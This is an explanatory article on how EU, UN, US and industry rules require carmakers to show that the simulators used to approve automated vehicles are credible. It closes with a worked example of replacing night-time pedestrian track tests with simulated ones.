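Regulators can demand to know what a developer simulated before one of its cars failed, which outsiders rarely learn. In the European Union, a manufacturer that wants to use simulated results to get an automated vehicle approved must show that its simulator is accurate enough to support them. Engineers call this a credibility assessment. American federal law lets manufacturers sell vehicles without prior approval, and the United Nations is partway through introducing its own rules.

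### What the EU regulation requires

The EU's rules are in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. A manufacturer applies to a type-approval authority, a national body that must approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. The regulation's simulation rules closely follow the New Assessment/Test Method, guidelines from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) that combine simulation with track tests, road tests, audits and monitoring after release. The quotations below come from the 2022 text on EUR-Lex. The European Commission (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026, including the annex that contains the simulation rules.

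The manufacturer collects its evidence in a "simulation handbook", which has to cover the following:

1. The manufacturer stores every version of the simulator that produced data for the approval, and records what changed between versions. If an engineer later finds an error in the tyre model, the manufacturer can trace which results relied on it.
2. It explains why it trusts the people who validate the simulator and the people who run the tests. If it relies on tools or data from another company, it also explains why it trusts those.
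3. It describes what the simulator is for, what assumptions it makes, what its limits are and how accurate it needs to be.
4. It documents the real data it used to adjust and check the simulator, and shows that this data covers what it wants to simulate. Brake measurements from dry roads, for instance, are little use for simulating wet ones.
5. It verifies the simulator, which means checking that the program correctly calculates what its designers intended. An engineer might halve the time step and confirm that the car still stops in the same place. The manufacturer also varies the settings to find out which of them affect the results most.
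6. It validates the simulator by comparing its results with real ones.
7. It estimates how uncertain the results are and adds a safety margin to allow for this. Some of the uncertainty is natural variation, such as the exact moment when a pedestrian steps out. Some is ignorance, such as not knowing how much grip the road has, and only this kind shrinks as engineers take more measurements.

How much checking a simulation tool needs depends on how badly people could get hurt if the tool is wrong and how much its results influence the driving system, so some tools need less than a full check. The assessor decides borderline cases.

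### Who sets the pass mark

The manufacturer chooses the metrics and the thresholds. The regulation suggests types of metric, such as how often the system detects an object, the car's position over time and the moment it starts to brake. But it sets no numerical limit for how closely simulation has to match reality. Instead, the manufacturer has to justify that "the tolerance for sim-real correlation is acceptable for the test objective".

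The authority then assesses the documents and "may carry out physical tests of the complete integrated tool". Because these tests are optional, a simulator could pass based on the manufacturer's own comparisons. The authority "may not substitute its judgment" for the manufacturer's on the competence of the staff.

One requirement seems too weak. The manufacturer can choose "one or more" options for what to validate, either separate parts of the simulator, such as the camera model and the brake model, or the whole simulator. This seems to let a manufacturer check every part separately without ever checking that they work together. Lambertenghi and colleagues argued that a simulator can be inaccurate as a whole even when its parts are accurate.

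The manufacturer must also validate enough scenarios that the simulator "will perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". Read literally, this requirement is impossible to meet, because no finite set of tests can prove it. In practice an authority probably has to accept a wide spread of scenarios and a good argument that the simulator behaves sensibly between them. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, has published an interpretation of the regulation that includes technical guidance on credibility assessment.

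After release, the manufacturer must show the authority every year that the vehicles' safety on the road is consistent with what it found before release. It must report a collision immediately if somebody needs medical help. If a car drives outside its operational design domain and the manufacturer needs to fix the cause, the manufacturer must report this within a month. Entering a closed freeway lane without hitting anything would not count as a "critical occurrence", because the definition requires a collision. The one-month rule could still apply if closed lanes were outside the car's domain.

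### The UN rules are not yet in force

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted what Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls a landmark for the industry. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes common safety requirements and a shared way to validate vehicles. The framework consists of two texts, which belong to different treaties and have different legal effects:

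| | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | UN Regulation No. 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1998 Agreement | 1958 Agreement |
| Status in late 2026 | Adopted | Draft, with time left for countries to object |
| Who it will bind | Nobody directly, since each country decides whether to write it into national law | Every country in the treaty that has not objected or opted out |

According to a United Nations notice (2026), the draft regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months of 30 July 2026. It would therefore be adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. Until then, neither text binds a developer by itself.

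Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the global regulation relies on a safety case and sets no single performance figure. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, the co-chair of the group that drafted both texts gave the forum a similar account in March. He said the texts depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict tests with pass marks.

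The proposed global regulation would require simulation as well as track and real-world testing, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The drafting has included credibility provisions since at least July 2024, when the group considered a proposal to turn earlier UN guidelines into rules on manufacturers' virtual testing (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2024). Two weeks before the vote, another proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would have required manufacturers to document each simulator's scope and limitations.

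London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, reports that the draft requires manufacturers to document their assumptions, sources of uncertainty and numerical errors, and to explain any discrepancies between simulated and real results. The draft requires quality to be proportionate to the risk but sets no specific level of realism. London works for rFpro, which sells simulators, so he has an interest in calling simulation mandatory, and his title overstates the draft's legal force because countries can decline to adopt it. But his description of the requirements fits the EU approach. He suggests that the drafters left out an accuracy threshold because accuracy depends so much on how a simulator is configured, and an industry group is still trying to agree on standard measures.

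Assessors can also run their own tests to confirm a manufacturer's claims. According to a European Commission paper from April 2026, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, these tests may be virtual if they stay within what the simulator can do. That saves money, but if the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, the simulator's errors will affect the confirmation as much as the original result. For example, if the simulator leaves out a brake delay, neither test would reveal it.

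The UN already accepts simulated evidence in narrower rules. It has adopted a December 2024 proposal to allow virtual testing as an alternative to physical tests of automatic emergency braking (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R152*, 2024). The UNECE regulation on driver assistance systems includes an annex on the credibility of virtual tests. But when officials and industry representatives met in May 2026 to discuss extending virtual testing to more vehicle rules, they still had to agree on how to handle uncertainty, safety margins, levels of credibility and the skills an auditor needs, among other points (GlobalAutoRegs, *Introduction of Virtual Testing*, 2026). An assessor's decision is most likely to depend on these four issues.

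A guidance document is meant to help authorities apply the two new texts consistently. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes a draft that would also advise on evidence. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain pointed out in September 2026 that the UN regulation has no provision for assessing some of its requirements.

### The United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. NHTSA does not approve a vehicle before sale, but it can investigate afterwards and seek a recall. A developer therefore doesn't normally have to convince a federal official that its simulator is accurate before its cars go on the road. A flaw in the simulator is more likely to be discovered after a failure, if investigators ask how the company tested the software.

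The United States belongs to the 1998 Agreement but not the 1958 one, so only the global regulation concerns it. In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), published in January, NHTSA asked the public whether the draft was feasible, whether it conflicted with American standards and how it might affect innovation. If the United States decides it can't adopt the regulation, it only has to explain why in writing.

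NHTSA is also updating its guidance on automated driving. It published a list of possible topics on 31 July 2026, and comments are open for a year. According to NHTSA's summary for the UN group, on GlobalAutoRegs, the topics include safety cases, work zones, emergency responders and "advanced testing methodologies", which presumably include simulation. Because the guidance is voluntary, a developer could ignore any chapter on simulator credibility without breaking federal law. The federal safety standards NHTSA is preparing for these vehicles would be binding.

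States can be stricter. A company needs a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles to run driverless cars there, and the department can restrict where they drive, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways. If Waymo uses simulated lane closures to show that it has fixed the problem, the department will have to judge whether the simulated closures resemble real ones.

### What UL 4600 and the ISO standards add

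UL 4600 covers the whole safety case. Developers can choose their own arguments, but they must address the topics listed in the standard, including the tools used to build and test the system. A developer that relies on simulation must therefore argue that its simulator is trustworthy, and an independent assessor reviews that argument.

ISO 34502 gives guidance on evaluating a driving system's safety scenario by scenario during development. According to the scope published in BSI's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, the standard applies only to limited-access highways, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian crossing a city street.

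ISO/PAS 34506, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, is newer and more directly relevant. Published in October 2026, it sets out how to assess a virtual test environment in open and closed loop. It doesn't apply to the validation of individual simulation models, so a developer would need another method for checking its camera model.

These standards bind a developer only if a law or contract adopts them. A carmaker could, for example, require its software supplier to follow UL 4600. Under the EU regulation, a developer can show that its simulation team is competent by using ISO 9001, a general standard for quality management, or a similar alternative.

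### Replacing track tests of night-time crossings

Suppose a developer runs 200 track tests of pedestrian crossings at night before each major software release, using a dummy that moves across the road. It wants to replace them with 10,000 simulated crossings. It would need at least the following evidence, and an assessor could reject any of it:

| Evidence | A reason to reject it |
|---|---|
| A stated scope, such as one adult crossing a dry, street-lit road at car speeds of up to 30 miles an hour | The simulated crossings include children or rain, which no physical test covered |
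| Measurements of street lamps, headlights, clothing and the camera's noise in the dark | The developer adjusted the camera model to daytime images |
| A check that finer time steps and more detailed rendering give the same stopping distances | The distances change |
| A list of the settings that affect the result most | The list omits how much light the pedestrian's clothing reflects |
| Paired runs of the same software on the track and in the simulator | Most of the pairs are easy cases, or the developer compared only the images |
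| A safety margin based on the differences within the pairs | The margin comes from an average that hides a group of bad results |
| Records of the versions used | The pairs come from a different version of the simulator |

The sixth row shows how much power comes with choosing the metric. Suppose the developer runs 60 pairs and measures how far short of the dummy the car stops:

| Dummy's clothing | Pairs | Average extra distance left by the simulated car |
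|---|---|---|
| Light | 50 | 0.1 m |
| Dark | 10 | 1.3 m |
| All | 60 | 0.3 m |

If the developer has set a tolerance of 0.5 metres for the overall average, the simulator passes. But when the pedestrian wears dark clothing, the real car starts to brake about a tenth of a second later than the simulated one and stops 1.3 metres further on. If the simulated car stops 1 metre short of that pedestrian, the real car would hit them. Before seeing the results, an assessor should ask for a separate tolerance for each group that could plausibly behave differently.

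The number of pairs also limits what the developer can prove. Suppose the car stops in time in all 60 pairs, both in simulation and on the track. By the rule used earlier for fatalities, this rules out a rate of false passes above about 5%, at 95% confidence. The ten pairs with dark clothing alone rule out only a rate above 26%. To rule out a rate above 1%, the developer would need about 300 pairs without a false pass, which is more than the 200 track tests it wanted to avoid. Running that many pairs makes sense only if they can support many later tests.

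The track test is itself a substitute for the road. A simulator that matches it has reproduced a dummy on a rail, but real pedestrians at night carry umbrellas, push prams, wear reflective strips and stop halfway across. The developer could check part of this by recreating recordings of real pedestrians at night in the simulator, then comparing the distance at which the software first detects each person in the recording and in the copy. That would test the camera model on real people, but it wouldn't show whether the car brakes in time.

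A reasonable assessor would probably let the developer use simulation for conditions that fall between those it has tested physically, but still require some of the track tests. The assessor could also choose a dozen new cases, have the developer submit simulated results for them, and then run the same cases on the track. Because the developer would submit its results first, it couldn't adjust the simulator to match the track results.

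### When the software, the conditions or the simulator changes

The EU regulation allows results to be "carried over from previous credibility assessments". Whether this is justified depends on what has changed since those assessments, but the simulation rules give no test for deciding.

If only the simulator changes, checking it again takes fairly little work. The developer runs the driving software from the original pairs in the new simulator and compares the results with the stored track runs. Those track runs are still valid because they show what that software did on a real track. A developer that keeps the old driving software could repeat this check automatically for every new version of the simulator.

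If the driving software changes, the check takes much more work. The measurements of lamps and brakes remain valid, but the stored track runs show how the old software drove. The new software may also be affected by image flaws that did not affect the old software. In the Munich street test, whether a camera network finished the route depended on the choice of simulated images, and a different network could well have different weaknesses. The developer can start by running the new software on stored real frames and their simulated copies. But it needs at least some new track runs to find out whether the real and simulated cars still behave alike, so it could not rely on the 300 pairs alone for the next release.

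A developer that widens its system's operational design domain needs new evidence for the added conditions. If it extends the night-time claim to rain, the dry-road results remain valid for dry roads. For wet roads, it has to measure road reflections, drops on the lens and tyre grip, then run new pairs of simulated and real tests in the rain.

A learned world model raises the hardest questions. In a conventional simulator, an engineer can usually replace the brake model without affecting the street lamps. Retraining a world model may change how it generates everything, including scenes that nobody meant to change, so the developer should rerun all the pairs. The developer must also keep the recordings of those track runs out of the training data. Otherwise the new model may match them because it was trained on them, and still simulate other pedestrians incorrectly.

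Some of the EU's verification steps fit a world model poorly. One suggested method compares the simulator's results with exact solutions, which exist for a braking equation but not for a video of a street at night. The manufacturer also has to test a wide enough range of inputs to find those that make the simulator behave unrealistically, and the range is practically endless for a model that accepts images and text. Simulators with a random element must be able to repeat a run exactly. A developer can usually arrange this by reusing the same random noise, but this doesn't show that the run is accurate, because a world model can repeat the same mistake every time.

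Regulators had begun to discuss these problems by October 2026. Japan asked how the UN rules should handle end-to-end systems, whose decisions are hard to inspect or reproduce, according to documents on GlobalAutoRegs. That month, the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers adopt an AI management system covering their data, training, testing and control of changes. One stated advantage is that authorities would not have to reapprove each updated model.

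Good change control is not evidence that a retrained model still matches the road, though it should catch many mistakes, and approving every update separately would be slow. Waymo presumably had procedures for reviewing changes when it released the August 2025 update that led to its school-bus recall.
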